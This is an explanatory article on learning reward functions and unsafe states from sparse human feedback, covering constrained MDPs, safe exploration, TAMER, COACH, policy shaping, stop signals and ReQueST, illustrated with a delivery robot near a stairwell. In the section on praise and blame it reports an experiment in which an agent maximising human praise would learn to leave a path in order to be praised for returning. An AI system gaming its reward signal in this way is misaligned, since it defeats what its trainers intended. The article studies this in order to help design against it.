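# Learning a human's reward function and avoiding unsafe states from sparse expert judgements

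## What the agent knows and what only the human knows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and receiving a numerical score for what it does. Nobody shows the agent the correct move, so it has to work out from the scores which behaviour is best. For a game like Go, the score is easy to write down because the rules determine who won. For many practical tasks, only a person can judge how well the agent is doing and which situations are dangerous, and that person can answer only a few questions about either.

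### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state, which for a robot might include its position, its battery level and what its camera shows. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. These probabilities, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, are the dynamics. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A policy may specify one action for each state, or it may give the probability of choosing each action in that state.

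The reward function $r(s, a)$ attaches a number to each step. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total over the whole trajectory:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points add 7.3 to the return if earned on the fourth step, but only 4.8 if earned on the eighth. At $\gamma = 1$ the return is a plain sum, which works as long as episodes are sure to end. Because the dynamics, and sometimes the policy, involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return. States, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a Markov decision process.

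### A separate score for danger

A designer can express danger inside the reward, as a large negative number for a crash. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning prefers two scores. In the set-up of *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, the reward measures how well the agent does the task and the cost measures safety. A cost function $c(s, a)$ gives a number for the danger of each step, and a limit $d$ caps how much of it may pile up:

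$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process. The idea predates its use in AI safety and is usually cited to a 1999 book by Altman. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays and losses low and throughput high. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that there can be several costs, each with its own limit.

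Anyone who asks a human for the cost limit should know which total it applies to. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) points out that the limit has to be on the same scale as the total it restricts, and that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode even where the algorithm uses discounted totals. A cost of 0.01 on each of 1,000 steps adds up to 10 without discounting, but to about 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

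The best policy under a limit may also have to choose at random. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows this with two states and two scores. An agent on the left can stay there and score zero on both, or move right, which earns +1 on the main score and −1 on the second. An agent already on the right earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second score must average at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. If it never moves, it meets the limit and averages 0.25 on the main score. If it always moves, it averages 1 but breaks the limit. The best permitted policy moves from the left a third of the time and averages 0.5. No weighted sum of the two scores singles out that policy, because for any single reward some non-random policy does at least as well. A limit on the second score is therefore not equivalent to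 a penalty, however well the penalty is chosen.

If the limit on visits to unsafe states is above zero, a good optimiser will use all of it. A person who says "keep away from the stairs" probably does not mean that the agent may go there on a third of its trips.

### Who knows what

In the ordinary constrained problem, the environment gives the agent a reward and a cost at every step. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) removes both signals. The agent starts without knowing the dynamics, the reward function or which states are unsafe. The user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but the agent can query the user only sparingly. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, call this the hardest version of the safe exploration problem, the problem of how an agent can learn about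 its surroundings without doing serious harm in the process.

The user knows the reward function only in the sense that they can look at a particular piece of behaviour and judge it. They cannot write the function out. Reddy and colleagues observe that people have little trouble defining a reward for a board game but may struggle to define one for driving a car or controlling a robotic arm.

The three unknowns also differ in how the agent can learn them. It can learn the dynamics with no human present, by recording what happens after each action, though somebody has to make sure that the recordings are collected safely, for instance by using careful demonstrations. But no number of these recordings can show the agent the reward or which states are unsafe. A film of a robot rolling down a flight of stairs shows where the robot ends up, but not that this is bad, because that depends on what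 people want.

Reddy and colleagues also require the agent to perform well in an environment with the same dynamics but possibly different starting states, where the true reward, not the learned model's prediction, determines its score. A reward model that is accurate only along paths from the training depot may be no use if the agent starts on the third floor.

For the version with a separate cost, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) treats both the cost function and the limit as unknown. It fixes the limit at zero and lets the learned cost function adjust to compensate, so a trajectory counts as unsafe if its total cost is above zero. The human therefore doesn't have to specify a limit, which few people could do sensibly.

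A robot that makes one decision a second makes 28,800 in an eight-hour shift, and a person who spent ten seconds judging each one would need 80 hours to label them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) raised the same objection to having a human approve risky actions as they come up, because there may be too many of them or they may come too fast for anyone to judge. The agent therefore has to judge reasonably well which actions are risky enough to ask about, and this is part of what it has yet to learn.

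### Why trial and error fails

Reinforcement learning normally depends on exploration, in which the agent tries actions that do not look best in order to find out what they do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes two common methods. In one, the agent occasionally picks a random action. In the other, it assumes that untried actions are good and tries them. Neither method is designed to avoid disaster. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan for a long time can get into more trouble than one that acts randomly.

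In a game, mistakes made while learning hardly matter. In a standard classroom exercise, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, and each time it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. It can fall hundreds of times and still learn an excellent policy. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that optimistic exploration assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving better afterwards.

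Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads permanently to Heaven, where the reward is high (say 1 per step), and the other permanently to Hell, where it is low (say 0). The agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Whatever rule it uses to choose, in at least one of the two possible arrangements it goes to Hell with probability at least 1/2. Over $T$ steps it then gets at least $T/2$ less reward on average than an agent that knew which action led to Heaven. More experience doesn't help, because the agent gets it only after making the irreversible choice.

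Plaut and colleagues argue that much of learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some work makes the assumption explicit, for example by returning the agent to its starting point at intervals, while other work builds it into the measure of success. If the agent is compared only with the best possible behaviour from its current state, then an agent trapped in a disastrous state scores perfectly, because no action available there would do any better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) presents what it calls a fundamental negative result for safe exploration. An agent designed to approach the best possible performance in every environment has to keep exploring, and if destructive states remain reachable, that exploration eventually destroys or disables it. The paper recommends giving up this standard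 goal and working out what safe exploration should aim for instead.

Engineers can prevent some accidents without asking a person for judgements by hard-coding the dangers. For example, a robot helicopter can have a routine that takes over whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that this works well when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but they probably can't do that for an agent that runs a power grid. Engineers can also train the agent in a simulator, where accidents do no real damage. But a simulator only models what happens after each action, so somebody still has to tell the agent which simulated events would be terrible if they were real.

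Human feedback does not automatically solve the problem either. Leike and Reddy explain that the methods available in 2019 asked the user to evaluate what the agent had already done, so the agent had to visit an unsafe state before anyone could tell it the state was unsafe.

### A delivery robot

In a small example, a robot carries a parcel across a building. It loses 1 point for every step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and passes an open stairwell. At step 2 the robot falls in with probability 0.1, and a fall ends the episode. The long route takes 8 steps and has no hazards.

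Suppose the agent has learned the map and the task score but has no idea that falling is harmful. A successful short trip returns $10 - 4 = 6$. A fall returns $-2$, for the two steps already paid. So:

$$\text{short: } 0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 5.2 \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 10 - 8 = 2$$

The agent takes the short route, which is the right choice given the information it has. It counts a fall only as a failed delivery, which leaves out the wrecked robot and any harm to people at the bottom of the stairs.

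Experience would not correct this choice. In a simulator that puts the robot back on its wheels after each fall, a thousand trips would average about 5.2 and confirm it. In a real building, the robot has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of making its first five trips without a fall. Each of those trips returns 6, so the short route looks even better than it is until a fall ends the experiment. The robot doesn't know how bad a fall is to the human. If it is worse than a loss of 32 points, the long route is better.

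### Two kinds of comment

The human can make two kinds of comment about this robot. An optimality comment is about whether some behaviour is the best way to do the task, such as "the short route is not the best way to go." A safety comment is about whether something is dangerous, such as "going past the stairwell is dangerous." The agent needs both kinds because it can't work out either one from the other.

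The optimality comment gives the agent a reason to avoid the short route, but the agent has not learned that there is a hazard, let alone where. The human could have made the same comment if the short route ran through a meeting room, or if they liked parcels to go by way of reception. If builders then block the long route, an agent with only the optimality comment may well go past the stairwell, since that is now the best route left, whereas an agent with the safety comment has grounds to stay where it is and ask.

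A safety comment leaves a different gap, because it doesn't show which safe behaviour is better. The long route is safe, but so is the long route with a pointless two-step loop added, which has a return of 0, and so is never leaving the depot. An agent that receives only safety comments can therefore satisfy all of them without delivering anything.

A route the human calls "dangerous" can still be the best one. If the parcel is a defibrillator and somebody upstairs has collapsed, the human may accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the robot, which would make the short route the best despite the danger. Whether the danger outweighs the benefit depends on how large each is, and neither comment includes that information.

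People can interpret the same question differently. When asked which route is best, one person may think only of the delivery and choose the short route, while another also considers the possible fall and chooses the long one. They may disagree only about what the question meant. Safety comments can be ambiguous too. Nine in ten short trips go fine, and a person who watches one of those might call it safe because nothing happened or dangerous because of what could have happened. The query's designer has to specify which meaning is intended before collecting answers, or the agent will learn from a mixture of two different quantities.

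### The order of the work

First, a person or an algorithm chooses which behaviour to show the human. The behaviour need not have happened. Reddy and colleagues have the human judge imagined trajectories, so a robot can learn that stairs are dangerous without falling down them. The human's answers then train a model, either of the reward or of a separate cost, that predicts how the human would judge behaviour they have never seen. The first model will be wrong in places, so the agent queries the human again, preferably about behaviour where the model is uncertain or its predictions look suspiciously favourable. In Reddy and colleagues' scheme, this loop runs until the user is satisfied, and only then does the agent act. The agent must then use the model to choose its actions. The delivery robot, for example, should go the long way round when the model predicts danger at step 2. The last step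 is to check the model for mistakes that the queries didn't cover, such as classifying a second stairwell on another floor as a corridor.

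## Choosing what to ask the human

The owner of the delivery robot could judge its driving by pressing a "good" or "bad" button as it drives, marking the point in a recording where it went wrong, hitting the emergency stop at the top of the stairs, or taking hold of it and turning it round. Some of these take much more work than others. They also give the robot different evidence, because a person who hits the emergency stop is warning it of danger and one who turns it round is showing it which way to go.

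### Praise and blame

The least demanding request is for a running score. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone) describes TAMER, a method in which a person watches the agent and rewards or punishes it while it acts. People react late, usually by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds will have made 6 to 24 more decisions before the person presses the button, so TAMER divides each score among the recent steps.

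TAMER trains a model to predict the score a person would give for any action in any state. According to the University of Texas at Austin, where the method originated, the agent always takes the action with the highest predicted score and ignores what might follow. It can do this because the person has presumably already thought about the consequences. For example, someone who sees the robot turn towards the stairwell presses "bad" before it falls. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to states described by a great many numbers.

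A person can score the robot's behavior by watching it attentively, without knowing how to drive it. But a single number doesn't distinguish optimality from safety. A −1 near the stairs might mean that the robot is about to fall or that it is moving too slowly.

### Reward or advantage

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether a standard reinforcement learning algorithm could learn from people's scores by treating them as the reward function. They asked 39 people online to train virtual dogs to reach a house by keeping to a path and staying out of the garden. Each person watched single moves and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

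The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop that follows the path and cuts back through the garden. The total should be zero or negative if an agent that maximises praise is to stay out of the garden. It averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

Suppose a good step earns 0.5 and a step in the garden loses 0.5. The loop has four good steps and two bad ones, so each lap earns 1. The trainer praises the dog for getting back on the path, and an agent that maximises praise learns to leave the path so that it can return. Without discounting, even a large bonus for entering the house doesn't help, because the agent can always do another lap first. The participants seem to have recognised this appeal, since 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. When 37 other people trained one dog over eight simulated days, the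 loop still earned an average of +0.67, though only 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

In the first experiment, people also interpreted the scoring task differently, although everyone had the same instructions and scale. Seventeen participants made optimality comments, praising correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 17 made something close to safety comments, praising any move that stayed on the path, including moves away from the house. Only one person's scores suited an agent that maximises praise.

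MacGlashan and colleagues propose that praise expresses *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent would otherwise have done:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose the robot's owner counts a fall as a loss of 200 points on top of the failed delivery. The route past the stairwell is then worth $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times (-202) = -14.8$. The long route is still worth 2, or 0 with the pointless loop. Choosing the looped route has an advantage of +14.8 and deserves strong praise if the robot has been going past the stairs every day, but it has an advantage of −2 and deserves mild criticism if the robot has been taking the direct long route.

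Real people behave like this. MacGlashan and colleagues had online participants train a virtual dog that walked through forbidden cells, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the slow route, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had earlier walked through forbidden cells, −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the slow route, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

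Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each score $f$ to adjust the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The numbers $\theta$ define the policy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes an action more likely and blame makes it less likely. The agent never plans to collect praise later, so it has no reason to leave the path just to be praised for returning. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH that also credits earlier actions converges under advantage feedback. The proof relies on advantage averaging zero over the agent's own choices, so feedback on later steps cancels out on average.

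On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. The trainer was a co-author who knew how to use it well, and someone less familiar with it might not do as well. TAMER learned the simpler behaviours but kept forgetting them. In one test, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, and later gave it a single reward for doing so. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove away.

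COACH produces a policy, though, not a reward model. Anyone who wants to train a reward model on praise has to record the agent's policy at the time, because the same behaviour may earn +10 at first and −10 later.

### "Right" or "wrong"

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, avoid scores altogether. The person labels an action "right" or "wrong", and the agent treats the label as evidence about whether that action is optimal. Suppose each label is correct with probability $C$, and an action has $p$ "right" labels and $q$ "wrong" ones. The probability of those labels is $C^{p}(1-C)^{q}$ if the action is optimal and $(1-C)^{p}C^{q}$ if it isn't. If both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a formula that depends only on the difference $\Delta = p - q$:

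$$P(\text{optimal}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For $C = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 2$, this is $0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)$, or about 0.94. A single "right" gives 0.8, and one "right" and one "wrong" cancel out, giving 0.5.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and that people are equally reliable in every state and for both labels. Independence is the most worrying assumption for safety. If the owner has never noticed the stairwell, they will call the short route "right" every time. After ten such labels, the formula gives odds of about a million to one in favour of a route that wrecks one robot in ten. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) concedes that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Asking a second person is therefore probably more useful than asking the same person again.

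In policy shaping, Griffith and colleagues multiply these probabilities by the agent's own estimates, which it learns from an ordinary reward signal. They tested this on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a program as the teacher, and scored the gain from 0 (the agent's performance with no teacher) to 1 (the highest possible total reward). With perfect labels after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.54 for a method that converted the labels into rewards. When only 55% of the labels were right, policy shaping made almost no difference (−0.01), while converting the labels into rewards made the agent worse (−0.47).

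The agent has to be given $C$, and errors in its value matter. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can produce a bad policy when labels are rare. At $C = 1$, a single mistaken "wrong" label rules out an action until a "right" label cancels it.

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who labelled moves in recorded games. With $C$ set at 0.7, agents trained on the volunteers' labels scored an average of 462 on one board and 413 on another, compared with 444 and 372 using a simulated evaluator's labels and 426 and 354 with no teacher. The simulated evaluator's labels led to lower scores than the volunteers' because it had only one winning strategy and marked every departure from it as wrong, including moves that would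 also have won, while the volunteers were more tolerant of such departures.

The volunteers gave no feedback on 30% of moves on average. Their labels were less useful when the researchers told them that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval (447 and 371) than as criticism (459 and 410). Interface designers therefore need to decide what silence means and tell users.

None of these labels is a safety comment. "Wrong" covers the move that gets Pac-Man eaten and the move that wastes a second.

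### Marking the bad part

Judging single moves out of context can be awkward. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum instead have the robot show a whole trajectory, which the person cuts into good and bad segments. A couple of cuts can label dozens of steps. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) point out that the person only has to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it.

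Critiques locate a problem more precisely than a verdict on the whole trip does. If the owner marks step 2 of the short route as bad, the robot can attribute the problem to the stairwell rather than the corridor before it. It still can't determine whether "bad" means dangerous or inefficient unless the designer has the owner mark segments as safe or unsafe.

The robot also has to decide which trajectory to show. Cui and Niekum's algorithm estimates how much each candidate would narrow down the possible reward functions, considering the ways a person might segment it. Brown and colleagues use a rule that needs less computation. They sample many reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each sample and each starting state, they calculate how much return the robot's current policy would lose compared with the best policy. They take the 95th percentile of these losses for each state and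 show the person what the robot would do from the state where it is highest. The robot can stop asking when this figure is below a chosen threshold in every state.

In 8×8 gridworlds, with randomly generated rewards in place of a person's, Cui and Niekum's method learned more from each query. But it took about 14 minutes (866 seconds) to choose each query, longer than most people would wait, while the faster rule took a hundredth of a second.

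### Stopping the robot

A stop signal is the closest of these forms to a pure safety comment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme in which the human checks each action before it takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with pits of lava. If it tries to step into one, the human blocks the move, leaves the agent where it was and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent learns to avoid lava without ever touching it. The scheme works with any learning algorithm because the agent is never explicitly told that somebody intervened.

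The human doesn't need perfect judgement. Suppose their estimate of each action's long-term value is off by at most $\beta$, and they block every action that looks more than $2\beta$ worse than the one that looks best. They will never block the best action, because its estimate can be at most $\beta$ too low and a rival's at most $\beta$ too high. Any action they let through is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best. For the delivery robot, the short route is 16.8 points worse than the long one, so a person whose estimates are within 3 points is certain to block it ($4\beta = 12$). A person whose estimates are off by up to 5 might let it through ($4\beta = 20$). The proof bounds the loss from a single action, and these losses can add up. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that makes a $4\beta$ mistake at every step can lose $40\beta$ in all.

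Stopping a robot shows that continuing was worse than standing still but, like any safety comment, doesn't show what the robot should do instead. It is also demanding for the person, who has to watch continuously and act before the harm occurs. A robot moving at one metre per second travels 20 to 80 centimetres during a reaction delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of humans in their experiments because real supervision would have taken a huge amount of work.

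### Corrections

When someone corrects a robot, they show it a better action. Corrections therefore give a lot of information about optimality, at least near the point where the person steps in. They are less clear about safety, because people redirect a robot to save time as well as to protect it from damage. The person also has to be able to do the part of the task they are correcting.

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compared corrections with good-or-bad evaluations using 12 participants, who had five minutes to get used to the controls. They trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, with five participants on each task. Every method started from the same 10 demonstrations and then ran for 100 training episodes, which took about 20 minutes. The percentages are how often the arm succeeded afterwards, with nobody helping:

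| Task | 10 demonstrations only | Evaluations | Corrections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a microwave | 78 | 81 | 74 | 92 |
| Push a button | 25 | 41 | 80 | 94 |
| Take the lid off a pan | 28 | 42 | 71 | 91 |
| Unplug a charger | 20 | 32 | 66 | 90 |

Corrections clearly beat evaluations in three tasks, and combining the two did best. In three of the four tasks, most of the improvement over corrections alone came from keeping all the steps, not from the evaluations. The corrections-only method discarded every step that the person hadn't corrected, including the good ones. A method that kept all the steps, without evaluations, reached 80% to 92%.

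Evaluations helped when a person couldn't fix a mistake, for example after the arm knocked an object off the table. The person could then mark the rest of the episode as bad so that the robot didn't learn from it. Less skilled participants did this more often and benefited more. Chisari and colleagues later trained a physical arm, but left out the evaluations-only method because it behaved too poorly to be safe.

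### One formula for all of them

A robot that receives a stop on Monday and a correction on Tuesday has to combine them somehow. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice. The designer specifies which options the person had and which trajectory each option stands for. If the person chose $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and $\psi(c)$ is the trajectory that option $c$ stands for, then:

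$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta \, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

In this formula $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better option, whereas earlier it stood for the error in someone's estimates. People choose at random when $\beta$ is zero and always choose the best option when it is very high. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses the expected reward over them.

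For a pairwise comparison, the options are the two trajectories. For a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given a robot arm, and each push stands for the arm's planned path, bent smoothly to fit that push. For a stop, the options are to press the button, which stands for the robot staying where it is for the rest of the trip, or to let the robot continue. Praise stands for what the robot did, and punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. This incorporates the finding that people judge behavior relative to their expectations.

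The delivery robot can use this formula to learn about the stairwell. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely. In one, a fall is no worse than a failed delivery, so the short route is worth 5.2. In the other, a fall costs a further 200 points, and the route is worth −14.8. The owner presses stop after the first step. Standing still for the remaining three steps would bring the total to −4 under either reward function. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability of a stop is:

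$$\text{fall harmless: } \frac{e^{0.2 \times (-4)}}{e^{0.2 \times (-4)} + e^{0.2 \times 5.2}} \approx 0.14 \qquad \text{fall costly: } \frac{e^{0.2 \times (-4)}}{e^{0.2 \times (-4)} + e^{0.2 \times (-14.8)}} \approx 0.90$$

Bayes' rule gives $0.90 / (0.90 + 0.14)$, so the robot should be about 87% sure that a fall is bad. If it had started at 10%, one stop would raise that to 42%.

The same calculation also treats silence as evidence. If the owner lets the robot pass without comment, the probability that a fall is costly drops from 50% to about 11%. That is reasonable if the owner was watching, but badly wrong if they were on the phone and never made a choice. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the designer may get them wrong, and the robot will then draw the wrong conclusion.

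Policy shaping assumes that a person is right with the same probability however much is at stake, while reward-rational choice assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the gap between the options grows. The second assumption seems plausible for dangers people can see, but if they haven't noticed a stairwell, it would greatly overestimate how likely they are to choose correctly.

### Letting the agent choose the question

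The agent can use a common formula to estimate how much each type of question would reduce its uncertainty about the reward, and ask the most useful one. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Callaghan (2024) also studied how an agent can choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and good-or-bad critiques.

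*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) applies the idea to safety. The robot already knows its task but not which side effects, such as broken vases, people mind. It has to choose both where and how to ask. To choose where, it groups states with similar features, such as those with a vase on carpet and those with one on a hard floor. It samples the groups equally at first, then concentrates on those where the latest answers differed most from its predictions.

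The method chooses a question format by scoring each one on the information gained from it so far, its burden on the person and the chance that they will answer, with a bonus for rarely tried formats. The printed formula divides by the information gain, which would favour the least informative formats, so anyone implementing the method should follow the description in the text.

The seven feedback formats include approval of single actions, corrections, choices between two actions and gaze tracking. The robot converts every answer into a label of no harm, mild harm or severe harm, with penalties of 0, 5 and 10. Some of the conversions are crude. After a correction, the robot assumes that every other action in that state was unacceptable, and it records the harm as severe unless the person states the severity. It therefore treats a comment that one action is better as a warning that all the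 others are dangerous. When the person has to choose the safer of two harmless actions, the robot still marks one of them as unacceptable.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method in four simulated environments. Programs supplied the feedback in three of them, and the fourth, the Atari game Freeway, used recordings of people's play and gaze. The method caused about as much harm as the best alternative, or less, but its caution made the robot worse at its task. In the vase environment, its average score for reaching the goal was 63.0, where lower is better, against 36.0 for a robot that ignored vases and 54.5 for one that knew all the penalties. The researchers say that the method doesn't affect task performance substantially, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% increase, though most of that increase came from having to avoid vases at all.

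When each format was used alone, corrections reduced harm with the fewest queries, and approvals needed many more. The best order also depended on the task. Comparing the robot's plan with a demonstration worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after them in the vase environment. A designer could hardly have predicted this, which is a good argument for letting the robot adapt.

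The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and that the robot already knows how burdensome each format is for this person and how likely they are to answer in it. Corrections, its most efficient format, also require the robot to carry out its plan in the states it is unsure about while somebody stands by to intervene.

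## Learning about danger from imagined behaviour

A person supervising a robot can stop or correct it only once it is heading for a danger, such as a flight of stairs. Reddy and colleagues designed an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) that lets an agent learn about such dangers before it is deployed. ReQueST composes imagined trajectories and shows them to a person as short videos. The person labels every step, and a reward model learns from the labels. Reddy and colleagues presented the algorithm at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020, with experiments in which a program did the labelling.

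### A simulator without rewards

ReQueST starts from recordings of the environment that contain no rewards. It uses them to train a generative model, which can produce new trajectories that resemble the recorded ones. One part of this model gives the probability that an episode starts in a particular state. The other part is a dynamics model. Multiplying their outputs gives the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, given the agent's actions:

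$$p_{\phi}(\tau) = p_{\phi}(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p_{\phi}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the numbers the model learned from the recordings. Suppose half of the delivery robot's recorded trips start in the depot, and driving past the stairwell leads to a fall one time in ten. The probability of a film in which the robot leaves the depot, drives past the stairwell and falls is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, and the probability of the same film without the fall is 0.45.

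If the agent sees through a camera, each state consists of thousands of numbers, which are difficult to predict directly. A second network therefore compresses each picture into a short code, the dynamics model predicts the next code, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture that a person can judge. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used this design for a driving game and compressed each frame from 21,168 numbers to 32.

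### Three labels and a price on danger

The person labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe". In the driving game, Kazantzidis and colleagues used "good" for reaching a new stretch of road, "neutral" for staying on road the car had already covered, and "unsafe" for touching the grass or the kerb.

ReQueST trains an ensemble of $m$ neural networks on all the labels collected so far. Each network takes in a step (the state, the action and the next state) and outputs a probability for each of the three labels. Training adjusts the networks so that they give higher probabilities to the labels the person actually chose. ReQueST averages their outputs and turns the average into a reward:

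$$p_{\theta}(c \mid s,a,s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{\theta_i}(c \mid s,a,s') \qquad\qquad \hat r(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p_{\theta}(c \mid s,a,s') \, R_c$$

The designer fixes the three values $R_c$ in advance. Suppose the ensemble gives a step a 0.6 probability of being good, 0.1 of being neutral and 0.3 of being unsafe. If "good" is worth 1 and "neutral" is worth 0, the reward depends on the price of danger:

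$$\text{unsafe} = -1: \; 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3 \qquad\qquad \text{unsafe} = -10: \; 0.6 - 3 = -2.4$$

The agent would seek out this step under the smaller penalty and avoid it under the larger one, with the switch at −2. The person's labels don't determine which side of −2 is right, because nobody asked the person how bad an unsafe step is.

The choice is easy to get wrong. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave "good" a value of 10 and "unsafe" a value of −1, to match how they scored the game. With those values, the same step earns 5.7, and even a step that is 90% likely to be unsafe and 10% likely to be good earns a slightly positive reward. That may be fine for a racing game where the worst outcome is a patch of grass, but it would be a poor setting for a robot near a stairwell.

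ReQueST also puts judgements of optimality and safety on a single scale. Each step gets only one label, so a person can't record that dashing past the stairwell with a defibrillator is both useful and dangerous. But the networks output a separate probability of "unsafe", so a designer who decides that a reward of −1 for unsafe steps is too lenient can change it to −10 without collecting new labels.

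### Four kinds of question

Almost any label is useful while the reward model is untrained. After a few hundred labels, labelling most steps would only confirm what the ensemble already predicts, so ReQueST has to look for steps whose labels would add information. It uses four objectives, each of which gives a trajectory a score $J(\tau)$. For each objective, ReQueST uses gradient descent to make repeated small changes to an imagined trajectory so that its score rises.

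**Uncertainty.** One objective looks for steps on which the networks disagree:

$$J_u(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{\theta_i}(c \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\theta}(c \mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The formula is older than ReQueST. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) attributes the formula to McCallum and Nigam, who used it in 1998 to choose documents for people to classify.

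Suppose two networks estimate the probability that a step is unsafe, and ignore the "neutral" label for simplicity. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, their average is 0.5, and each network is the same distance from it:

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

If both networks give 0.5, the average is again 0.5 but the score is zero. A method that used only the average would treat the two cases as equally uncertain, even though an answer can settle a disagreement between the networks. In the first case, if both networks were equally credible beforehand, the answer "unsafe" makes the first network nine times as credible as the second. When both give 0.5, the answer favours neither. The step may be a borderline case, such as a robot with one wheel on the edge of the top stair, where people's labels would vary however many the agent collected.

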